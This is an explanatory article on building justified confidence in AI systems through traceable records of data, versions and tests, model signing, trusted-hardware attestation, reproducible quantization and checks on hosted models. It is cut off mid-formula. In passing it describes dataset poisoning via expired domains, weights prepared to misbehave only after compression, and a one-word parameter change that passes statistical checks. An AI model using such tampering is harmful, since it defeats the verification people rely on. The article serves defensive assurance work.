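# Justified confidence in AI systems: traceable records, transparency and what test evidence can establish

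## What justified confidence means and what it rests on

Justified confidence in an AI system is confidence in a stated claim about the system, backed by evidence and by reasons why the evidence bears on the claim. The term comes from systems and software engineering, where "assurance" means both the grounds for such confidence and the work of producing them. An organisation needs justified confidence whenever it has to decide how far to rely on a system, and may later have to explain that decision to a regulator, a customer or a court.

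Suppose a retailer wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, refunds and products. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large number of examples. The developer tests version 3.2 with 3,000 safety prompts (requests written to draw out a harmful or forbidden answer) and finds no failures. The retailer now plans to use version 3.2 for ten million requests a month. The test result is clearly good news, but it is much less clear what the retailer can conclude from it about those ten million requests.

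### Where the term comes from

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software assurance* (2025), a vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore requires a claim, and the question "is the assistant safe?" can't be answered in these terms until somebody writes down what the assistant must or must not do. The more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need. A retailer whose clerks read every answer before it goes out can accept weaker evidence than one that lets the assistant issue refunds unsupervised.

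The standard also distinguishes the degree of confidence in a claim from the likelihood that the claim holds, though it treats the two as closely related. Version 3.2 might almost never fail even though nobody has good grounds for believing so. More testing might then leave the estimated failure rate unchanged but still improve the decision by narrowing the range of plausible rates. The standard omits two things that matter for AI. It contains no methods for measuring any particular property, and it leaves out the vocabulary for a service that somebody operates and manages on an ongoing basis, as the assistant is after launch.

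The phrase entered American AI policy in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its final report. In the seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners took the phrase from the 2019 edition of the standard and demanded that agencies develop and field AI only with justified confidence. They wrote that those who use AI must work out for the circumstance at hand "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence".

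The commissioners also warned that people over-trust machines in some settings and under-trust them in others. A manager may rely on the assistant because it writes fluently, or drop it after a newspaper reports one embarrassing answer. Neither attitude shows whether a claim about the assistant is true. Attitudes still matter in practice, however. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), even if a system meets all its requirements, users will not regard it as dependable unless someone can convince them that it is. It is sensible to establish the grounds for trust first, and then to trust the system in proportion to them.

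Justified confidence in an AI system differs from the confidence score, such as 0.97, that many models produce with an output as a measure of how certain it is. A draft on explainable AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confidence" in this second sense. Under the draft, as the law firm Wiley summarised it in *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a system with too little confidence in a decision should not supply it to the user. The score concerns one output and comes from the model whose reliability is in question. A model can attach 0.97 to a wrong answer. Such scores become useful evidence only through testing, for example if testers collect several thousand answers with scores near 0.97 and find that about 97 percent are right.

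### Claim, evidence and argument

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a statement that is either true or false. It concerns a clearly defined property and can set limits on the property's value, the uncertainty about that value, how long the claim applies and the conditions under which it applies. For the assistant, a claim specific enough to check might be: "From January to June, on requests in English from the retailer's customers, version 3.2 discloses another customer's data or gives dangerous product advice in fewer than one request in 100,000, with at most a 5 percent chance that the true rate is higher."

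Evidence is the data that an argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Here it would include the 3,000 prompts, the answers and the verdicts on them. The argument is the reasoning that connects the data to the claim. Engineers put the claim, argument and evidence together in a document called an assurance case, which has its own notations and review methods.

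The standard requires the argument to be valid, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In a sound assurance case, the premises must also be true. A set of 3,000 past tests guarantees nothing about next month's requests, so the writer of the argument has to add premises that close the gap, such as that the test prompts resemble what customers will send, or that the developer will not change the model in the meantime. Those premises may be doubtful, but stating them in writing allows others to challenge them.

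The National Research Council found that companies sold consumer software in the mid-2000s with few explicit claims about what it would do. Apple and Adobe supplied programs "as is" and "with all faults", Google offered no warranties for its services, and Microsoft promised only that its software would substantially match the accompanying materials for 90 days. Plenty of this software worked well, but a hospital that wanted to depend on it could not find out which properties the maker vouched for and had no claims to test it against.

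In 2022, Emelia Probasco of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed several AI systems that were backed by weak evidence. Organisations had fielded facial recognition systems that identified innocent people as criminals, and background checks that wrongly screened out people in need of public services. In both cases, the implied claim was that the matches or screening decisions were accurate. Probasco argued that, in their enthusiasm to adopt such systems, organisations sometimes fail to examine their accuracy closely before deployment.

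A missing argument is harder to notice because a claim and some evidence are both present. The National Research Council recounts that the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket, but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held. The software's record on Ariane 4 was real evidence, but the project lacked a sound reason why that evidence should apply to a different rocket.

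Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on the same gap in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented test practices with AI agents in mind, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps and act through tools. They concluded that test results for such systems can satisfy every procedural requirement and still give no good reason to expect the systems to behave the same way in use. Their explanation applies well beyond the military. Testers examine a specific system under particular conditions, sample points and measures. The results support a claim about the system in use only to the extent that each of these matches actual use.

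### Why older test methods fall short

NSCAI held that the testing used for traditional systems was "not sufficient" to assure that AI would perform as intended, and called for an entirely new type of testing. It said that AI systems are brittle near the limits of their competence, that those limits are hard to anticipate, and that there was too little scientific understanding of why, when and how the systems fail.

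The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats a program that follows human-written procedures as "just software", even if people call it AI, and considers standard testing methods adequate for it. In machine learning, developers instead run a process in which a model learns a procedure from many examples, with corrections for wrong outputs. The result is a set of numbers called parameters. A language model may have billions of them, and they generally have no straightforward interpretation.

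A programmer can write the rule that customers may return goods within 30 days as a line of code, and a tester who reads that line and tries days 30 and 31 learns nearly everything about it. Nobody writes such a line inside an AI assistant's model. The developer can put the rule into the assistant's written instructions, and its answers will usually follow it, but no document states in full how the assistant will respond to a customer who fell ill on day 29 and writes in a mixture of English and Polish. Assurance normally offers two kinds of confidence, which ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish: that a system, as specified, meets real needs, and that the finished system meets its specification. The second is weakened when the specification is incomplete. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes knowing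 which requirements to test against as a fundamental and persistent difficulty.

Because training examples shape a system's behaviour, a change in the data can change the system even if the code stays the same. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the Commission's chapter, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) regard training data as no less important than code. Developers therefore need to track versions of both to be able to repeat a test.

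The assistant may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a small change of wording may change the answer a great deal. This undermines the usual practice of generalizing from a few tests to many cases. A bridge that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will hold at 15, and the National Research Council gave this kind of continuity as the reason limited testing works for physical products but rarely for software. The problem is worse for learned systems. The research office of the Department of Defense notes that they often react chaotically to small changes of input, and that testers have no underlying theory for interpolating between test points or extrapolating beyond them.

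The system also changes often, as developers retrain the model, edit its instructions or connect new tools. The same office says testers can no longer expect a fixed configuration, and wants testing to continue after a system enters service. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change without a new release, because it keeps information from one session to the next.

"Entirely new" was probably too strong. The National Research Council had already concluded in 2007 that testing alone is usually insufficient for ordinary software, and it expected engineers to fill the gap by analysing the program. The National Academies backed the Commission's call for continuous testing but held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as they do to aircraft. The larger change is that engineers can rely less on analysis, because they learn far less from inspecting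 billions of parameters than from reading code. Confidence therefore depends more on tests, and on knowing exactly which system was tested.

### Traceability, transparency and explainability

Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a system or test result back to the data, code, settings and decisions that produced it, and forward again. Horvitz and colleagues call it critical for high-stakes systems and want the records to cover development and testing, operation, user behaviour and audits. The US Defense Department uses "traceable" more broadly, for an ethical principle that also requires the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development.

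Transparency concerns who may see the information. Probasco at CSET warned against conflating it with traceability, and a developer can easily have one without the other. It can keep a perfect internal record and show it to nobody, or publish a long report about a model without linking the scores to the version that customers use. Readers also need different information. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) describes items of information and their relevance to different stakeholders. Openness also carries risks. Horvitz and colleagues caution that an adversary may use interfaces to audit trails to learn how a system works and attack it.

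Explainability concerns why a system gave a particular output. In the NIST draft that CSET compared with the Defense Department's principles, an explanation represents the mechanisms behind an algorithm's operation, while interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. Suppose the assistant refuses a refund to a customer who was entitled to one. Good traceability lets the developer establish that version 3.2 gave the answer, and which instructions and copy of the refund policy it was using. Transparency determines whether the customer or a regulator may see that record. The record may not show what in the customer's message led to the refusal, and to find that out the developer needs an explanation of how the model works. The retailer can justify a claim about how often refunds go wrong without such an explanation, although having one would help it predict where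 they will go wrong.

### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

The retailer, then, has one piece of evidence and very little argument. Anyone who wants to rest a claim about ten million monthly requests on the clean result has to ask:

- Which system did the testers examine? "Version 3.2" may mean the model alone, or the model together with the instructions, tools, filters and settings that customers will meet.
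- Are 3,000 tests enough? A single month will bring more than 3,300 requests for every prompt in the test, and what a run without failures can prove depends on how low a failure rate the retailer needs.
- Which inputs did the testers use? They wrote prompts to provoke bad answers. Customers write with typing errors, in anger, over long conversations, and about products that did not exist when the test took place.
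- Who judged the answers? A person, a program that searches for forbidden words or another model decided that none of the 3,000 was a failure, and any of these can miss one.
- What has changed since? The developer may have edited the instructions, the retailer may have loaded a new refund policy, and the customers in December may want different things from the customers in June.

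## Recording data, versions and test results

A test report and a retailer's contract can both name version 3.2 of an AI system but refer to different weights, instructions or tools. Checking whether they match requires records made at the time, because nobody can work out a model's history from its parameters.

### Building a lineage record

The developer first computes a hash of each artefact. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a hash. A file name or web address, however, can stay the same when the contents change. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes research showing that an attacker who acquires an expired domain name can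 replace the parts of a public training dataset hosted there. A developer who had recorded hashes of the original files would see that the altered files didn't match, but would not notice the change from the addresses alone.

The developer then records each transformation, meaning any step that turns some artefacts into others, such as cleaning a dataset, training a model or running a test. Each entry contains the hashes of the inputs and outputs, the script, its settings, the software versions, the time, and the person or program responsible. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses a web standard called PROV for these entries, which describes them in terms of entities (things), activities (what happens to them) and agents (whoever is responsible).

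Kalokyri and colleagues used it to follow a model that outlines suspected tumours on prostate scans, within a European project that has gathered more than 14,300 patient cases. One activity in their record converts scans from the hospital's file format to one that the training software can read. Another produces an outline on a single patient's scan, and its entry identifies the expert who drew it and the drawing tool. They also want to record the expert's years of experience, because training on poor outlines produces a poor model. Their fingerprints use MD5, an old hash function that will catch an accidental change. However, cryptographers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one together and swap them later.

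Linking the entries into a graph takes little extra work, because the output of one step is the input of another and has the same hash in both entries. One path through the assistant's graph might be product-advice dataset → training run → version 3.1 → further training → version 3.2 → test → "no failures in 3,000". Engineers can follow the links in either direction.

Developers still have to decide how much to record. Kalokyri and colleagues describe a trade-off between the burden of capturing everything and the risk that nobody can later reproduce the model or understand the choices behind it. Their answer is to document the model that developers finally select and leave out the other training runs. That keeps the record small but omits the number of candidates. If a team tries forty models and keeps the one with the best score, a reader of the record can't tell that part of that score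 is luck.

### What a test record must hold

A test is another activity in the graph, and the weights are only one of its inputs. Without a record of the following items, nobody can tell what was tested to produce the clean result for version 3.2.

| Item | Entry for the assistant's test | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Hash of the weights, and the dated model name that the server used | "3.2-latest" may point to different weights on different days |
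| System instructions | Hash of the text that precedes every customer's message | One added sentence about refunds can change thousands of answers |
| Tools and filters | Order lookup connected, refund tool disconnected | An assistant that cannot issue refunds cannot issue a wrong one |
| Prompt set | Hash, size, languages and origin of the 3,000 prompts | The developer may have trained the model on the same prompts |
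| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 (how freely the model picks less likely words) | The assistant may behave more steadily in the test than in use |
| Number of runs | One answer per prompt | A prompt that fails one time in twenty will usually pass once |
| Judge | Judge model 4, with its instructions and pass mark | Another judge may count failures in the same answers |
| Exclusions | 42 prompts timed out | "None in 3,000" may mean none in 2,958 |

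Recent proposals for AI agents contain most of these fields. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) has one field for the model that a program requested and another for the model that answered. Other fields record tool versions, the hashes of any policy documents the agent read, an accountable owner and the human reviewers. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, designed the format for agents that write code. They don't report any use of it in practice, so its value for test records is a reasonable guess.

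In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) proposes that every piece of evidence include a list of the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, tool, policy or hardware environment. Koch also classifies each result as pass, fail, error or unknown. The 42 timed-out prompts are errors, and counting them as passes would slightly overstate the assistant's demonstrated performance. Koch also requires that a passing result not mask a failing one for the same claim, so the developer must keep records of failed tests.

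### Tracing two flaws

Imagine that the developer learns of two flaws in the same week. A dataset of product advice, compiled from suppliers' leaflets, wrongly marks a bleach-based cleaner as safe to mix with an acidic descaler. And judge 4, one of several versions of the language model that marks the assistant's answers, passes every answer in Polish whatever it contains. Testers confirm that judges 3 and 5 handle Polish properly. The graph holds four versions of the assistant:

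| Version | Starting point | Data added | Judge in its test | After the dataset flaw | After the judge flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Base model | Past conversations | 4 | No path from the flaw | Withdraw the result |
| 3.1 | 3.0 | Product advice | 3 | Withdraw the version | Result stands |
| 3.2 | 3.1 | Refund dialogues | 4 | Withdraw the version | Withdraw the result |
| 3.3 | 3.0 | Refund dialogues | 5 | No path from the flaw | Result stands |

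Only the training run for version 3.1 has the product-advice dataset among its inputs. But the training of 3.2 started from the weights of 3.1, so the bad leaflet is part of its training history too. An engineer who read only the entry for 3.2 would miss this and clear the version, because the entry lists only refund dialogues. Version 3.3 has the same added data as 3.2 but is unaffected by the leaflet, because it started from 3.0.

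The graph shows which versions the leaflet could have reached, but not whether it did any harm, since a model may learn nothing from one wrong line among thousands. To find out, the developer can take 3.1 and 3.2 out of service and ask them a few hundred questions about cleaning products. Their old test results still accurately record how those versions answered those prompts, but they don't apply to a retrained replacement, which has new weights and a new hash. If the testers had also copied their reference answers from the leaflets, the graph would have a second path, from the dataset through the prompt set to every result that relied on it, and those verdicts would have to be withdrawn too.

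The flaw in the judge casts doubt on every result that judge 4 produced, including the clean one that the retailer relied on. The four versions themselves are unaffected, unless the developer also used the judge's verdicts to pick training examples. Suppose 240 of the 3,000 prompts were in Polish. Setting aside the timeouts, the developer now has at most 2,760 clean verdicts and 240 answers that no one has properly judged. If it kept the answers, judge 5 can mark them within the hour. If it kept only the score, it has to run the test again, and for an old version like 3.0 the instructions and tools may no longer exist.

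Gaps in the graph make the search much wider. Koch holds that knowing only part of what a result depends on is not evidence that nothing has changed, and should lead to more re-testing in higher-risk work. If somebody had forgotten to list the inputs of version 3.3, the developer would have to treat that version as suspect too.

### Tools for keeping the records

Most of the raw records come from experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, which log settings, scores and output files during training runs. These tools work well for teams comparing their own runs. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) object in *Atlas* that they typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. Someone with access could alter a score, and the retailer would have no way to tell.

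A bill of materials lists what a product contains, an idea that software engineers borrowed from manufacturing. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are published standards that now have fields for models and datasets. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries issued voluntary guidance on the minimum such a list should contain, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026). The minimum includes a hash of the model, the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, and the hash, origin and labelling steps of each dataset. The performance fields cover security benchmarks and service measures such as uptime, so a test for dangerous product advice would need a separate field.

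The developer could use a bill of materials to find every product that contains the bad leaflets, provided each product's inventory lists its predecessors. The bill would not show who added the leaflets or whether anybody reviewed the change, which is the limit Kainan and Hershman see in these formats. Koch makes the related point that a list of components can't establish that the assembled system meets a requirement.

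Attestations are signed statements about the steps themselves. The in-toto framework supplies a standard form for them, with the artefact's hash, the type of claim and the claim. The owner of a process can also specify who must carry out each step and in what order, so that a checker can detect if somebody skipped the safety filter. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses the in-toto form to describe how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record gives the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment and the hashes of all dependencies. For a model, the builder would be the training service, and the dependencies would include the data and the starting weights.

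The OpenSSF model signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, has a narrower purpose. A model usually consists of several files: weights, configuration, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that the publisher lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list once, in a separate file. A recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. One signature over the whole list is safer than one per file, because with separate signatures a recipient could end up with new weights and an old configuration, each validly signed. The format covers the finished bundle, and fields for training data and hardware were only planned when it launched.

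The chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes NVIDIA. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that signatures are needed even when the download site is secure, because companies copy models through mirrors, internal proxies and offline transfers, and only a signature travels with the files. But a signature helps only those who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual work.

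### What a valid signature proves

A signer combines the hash of a file with a private key to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. This rules out a tampered copy from a compromised website and prevents the developer from later denying that it issued the file.

How reliably a signature identifies the signer depends on how well the signing key is protected, because anyone who steals the key can sign as its owner. The Sigstore project reduces this risk by issuing short-lived keys tied to an ordinary login and recording each signature in a public log.

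Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true or includes every relevant fact. The developer's signed statement that judge 4 found no failures in 3,000 prompts still passes every cryptographic check after the discovery about Polish, because the statement itself hasn't changed. A signature also doesn't make a system safe. The Coalition for Secure AI, which has an interest in promoting signing, says that signing alone doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

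The coalition sorts signed claims into three kinds, which cover a file's integrity, how it was made, and other properties such as a test score. Each claim has the form "as attested by identity A". The coalition advises recipients to decide which identities they trust, believe those parties' valid statements, and trust a party less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This arrangement is sensible between companies that deal with each other for years. It is weaker for claims about rare failures, because a false one may go undiscovered for a long time.

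It is even harder to establish that test records are complete. A developer could run five tests, sign the best result and delete the other four, and the signature would still be valid. A public log that allows additions but not deletions would preserve whatever the developer entered, but it could not make the developer enter every result. One remedy would be for the developer to log a plan for each test before running it, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

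The coalition advises producers to sign an artefact as soon as it exists, because an insider can alter a model between the end of training and its publication. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A signature also stops matching once anyone compresses the model, which is the problem *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses.

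### Atlas: trusted hardware and a public log

All the methods described so far rely on the word of a person or company. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, partly replaces this with evidence from the machine that carries out the step. It runs the step inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates its memory from the rest of the computer and can sign a measurement of the software running in it.

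Before each step, Atlas hashes every input and checks the hash against the expected value. While the step runs, Atlas tracks the settings and the changes to the model. It then signs a record of all this with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so nobody can remove a step from the chain without being noticed.

The records go into a public log structured as a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single "root" hash is left. Changing an old entry would change the root. To check a model, a customer's auditor first checks that the signatures and file hashes match, then that the expected software ran, and finally that the chain leads back as far as the auditor's policy requires.

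Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a widely used language model that is small by present standards, and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8 percent longer in every case. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and the trials are far removed from training a commercial language model. Developers train such models on many graphics processors (GPUs), and the researchers name poor support for attesting GPUs as an obstacle. The design assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that whoever runs the log is honest. It does not cover physical attacks on the machines.

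If all of that holds, Atlas would give the retailer much better evidence that the developer trained version 3.2 as it says. But it would not have caught the bleach error. It would have recorded the leaflets with a correct hash and linked them to every later version.

### Which examples a model learned from

The graph for the assistant treats the product-advice dataset as a single object. If the dataset holds 50,000 entries and one is wrong, its link to version 3.1 doesn't show whether the model was trained on that entry. A filter may have removed it, or the developer may have set it aside for testing or stopped training before reaching it. For the same reason, the developer can't use the graph to tell a customer whether her messages were used to train the model.

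*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) proposes FG-Trac, a system that keeps a log for each data example. It gives the example a hashed identifier, records whether it was used for training, validation or testing, and links it to timestamped events and model versions. For models that combine several types of data, it can also log how much weight each type received. FG-Trac gathers the logs into a Merkle tree and stores the root on a blockchain, where the developer can't replace it unnoticed.

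FG-Trac also estimates what each example did to the model. At a few saved points in training, called checkpoints, it computes the gradient of the error on an example, which is the direction in parameter space in which that error rises fastest. The influence of training example *j* on a prediction for example *i* is then

influence(*j* → *i*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> ∇ℓ(θ<sub>c</sub>, *i*) · ∇ℓ(θ<sub>c</sub>, *j*)

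where θ<sub>c</sub> stands for the parameters at checkpoint *c*, ℓ for the error, and the dot for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the error on *j* also lowers it on *i*, and the score is positive. In a trial on 60,000 small photographs, one picture of a deer scored between about +9 and +12 on other deer and about −1.6 on frogs, cats and horses.

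In that trial, logging lengthened each pass through the data by less than 2 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.2 percent against 76.4 without it. Logging slowed training much more on brain scans from two medical datasets of 871 and 582 people, where Chen and colleagues used a more complex model and each pass took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. The logs took up about 20 kilobytes per photograph but roughly a megabyte per patient, so extrapolating from either figure to a language model would be risky. Computing the influence scores looks like the bigger problem, since the work grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters. A developer might keep only the log of which examples the model saw and when, and compute influence just for a suspect entry, such as the leaflet.

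Chen and colleagues concede that FG-Trac does not address operators who deliberately bypass the logging. They suggest combining it with the kind of trusted hardware Atlas uses.

### Costs, and the fields that people leave empty

Hashing takes little computing time for a dataset that changes once a month, but more for a large model that a company wants to check every time it starts. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters, with ordinary methods. Their own system hashes on the GPU and is up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets, so computing time looks like a problem that engineers can solve.

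Some documentation still takes a developer's time. In the system of Kalokyri and colleagues, software records the settings, libraries and final scores automatically, but a developer must enter the problem the model addresses, its intended purpose, its risks and any ethical concerns. A hospital or retailer would most want to read these manual entries. The framework requires them when a developer registers a model for production, but a busy developer can still fill them in with a line that contains very little information.

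Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate a bill of materials from the public pages of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face. The average completeness score was only 54 out of 100. Fields that a program can fill automatically, such as name and version, were always present. The tool found a licence for 73 percent of the models, at least one named dataset for 39 percent and training settings for 25 percent. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions had any real content.

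The score measures whether a field has an entry, and an entry can be wrong. Some developers surely also keep better records in private than they publish. The G7 group's guidance is to write "unknown" where a version number or a model's hash is missing, which at least lets a reader distinguish a known gap from an oversight. But if a supplier announces a fault in its leaflets, a retailer that has built its assistant on one of the 59,398 models with no named dataset still cannot tell from the bill of materials whether the assistant is affected.

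## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

If a version of the assistant other than the one tested answers customers, the retailer no longer has reason to apply the clean result on 3,000 prompts to their requests. The new version may behave almost identically, but a change too small to affect an average score can still make a rare, dangerous answer twice as common.

Deployed systems come to differ from their tested versions in several ways, often unintentionally. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. The chatbot Grok ran under altered system instructions on three occasions, which its makers blamed on rogue employees twice and on a bad update once. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to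 one model. Checking a hash of the model weights would not have detected either problem.

A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. It announced the change in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

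An assistant with a memory can change even if nobody modifies it. Suppose it notes after one conversation that a manager approved a late refund, and then reads that note before every later conversation. The weights and instructions still match their hashes, but the assistant may now grant refunds more readily. The retailer could clear the memory between sessions, or test the assistant with a realistic memory loaded and keep a hash of that memory too.

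### Compressed copies of open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who run the model on their own computers typically use a compressed copy. The compression method, called quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number to multiply by that scale. A third party usually makes the compressed copy, so the developer's signature covers the original file but not the one people run.

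Reproducible builds address a similar problem in ordinary software. An independent party compiles the published source code in a recorded environment and checks that the result matches the distributed program byte for byte. More than 96 percent of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass this check. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai investigated whether the same check is possible for compressed models.

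They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common file format for compressed models, as of August 2026. Two contained no weights, which left 198. For each one they looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the compression program
- the calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters and help the program choose the scales
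- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the compression program

None of the 198 repositories recorded its build environment, so an outsider could not verify any of them from the records. The format has no field for this information, and only 19 of the repositories' descriptions included the release of the compression program. But an outsider could obtain both the weights and any calibration data for 148 repositories if the weights of the declared base model are accepted, or for 111 if the repository itself must hold the full-precision weights.

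The build environment matters because it affects rounding. A compiler may fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. When two scales are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the stored weights. Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on two common types of processor, x86 and Arm, using default builds of the same program. The files differed for three of the four formats they tried. When they switched fusion off, the files matched for all four, with no measurable loss of quality for the one model and format they checked.

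### What the rebuilding trial found

Liu and Tsai tested whether these files can be reproduced, since the figure of zero alone does not show that they can't. They took four repositories from a publisher that discloses more than most and tried to rebuild two compressed files from each. The published descriptions were enough to rebuild only one of the eight.

The descriptions did not say whether the compiler had fused the arithmetic, or give the publisher's recipe for storing some parts of a model more precisely than others. With both settings supplied, the researchers rebuilt 7 of the 8 files exactly on x86 and 5 of 8 on Arm. Two of the Arm failures came from blocks of zeros, which the two types of processor store under different codes with the same numerical value. The file that failed on both came from an older release of the program, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction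 set. None of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced that file.

So the zero measures what publishers disclose. The header of each published file contained the recipe, and a publisher could state the compiler setting in one line. But the trial doesn't show how many of the 198 would rebuild, since all eight files came from one unusually open publisher and one family of models. Publishers would also have to supply their calibration data. When the researchers recalculated one set from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the recalculated set changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of parameters.

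An exact rebuild shows that the compressed file came from the stated inputs by the stated process, but it can't show that the inputs were harmless. Researchers have demonstrated an attack in which someone prepares full-precision weights so that the model misbehaves only after compression. An exact rebuild from those weights would reproduce the harmful file. It would also reproduce a file made harmful by calibration data that the publisher chose maliciously.

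A match also doesn't mean that test results for the original model apply to the compressed file. If the testers examined the full-precision model, a rebuild shows the retailer where its compressed file came from, but nobody has tested that file. Running the 3,000 prompts on the compressed file and recording its hash would be simpler and more useful.

Accepting a near match is risky because someone who doesn't know the build environment might mistake deliberate changes for rounding differences. Liu and Tsai changed the parameters for a single word slightly enough to pass all three of their statistical checks, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They therefore want rebuilds to match exactly. Under their proposal, the party that compresses the model would sign a list of all its inputs, and independent rebuilders would publish their results in a public log. They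 also want the compression program to switch off fusion by default, but that change was still awaiting acceptance in September 2026.

Even the right file on disk can change before it runs. Gan and Ghodsi therefore compute the hash once the weights are in the GPU's memory, which catches any earlier tampering. Their design assumes that whoever runs the check is honest, so it protects a company from outsiders who alter its files but not a customer from a dishonest company.

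### Comparing hosted models by their answers

A retailer that rents a model through an API (an interface through which programs send requests) has no model file to hash. It sees only the model's answers, and the provider may have changed any part of the system that produces them.

This problem drew wide attention in 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Each version classified 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or not prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent between the two versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

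Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noting that the first version of the study had tested only primes. They added 500 composite numbers with no small factors and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The revised study's composites included even numbers and multiples of five, which are much easier to spot, and this is probably why the March model still scored well there. OpenAI also offered the two versions under separate names, so the study is not evidence of a secret change. For a retailer, though, a change in behaviour is enough to make an old test result unreliable, whether or not the model became less capable.

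Asking a hosted model to identify itself is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed three models to say that they were Meta's LLaMA, and correct identifications fell sharply. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text from original models and text from compressed copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

Comparing many answers statistically works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same 25 prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) and to a trusted copy of the model, and collected about ten answers to each prompt from both. They then measured the distance between the two sets:

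D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

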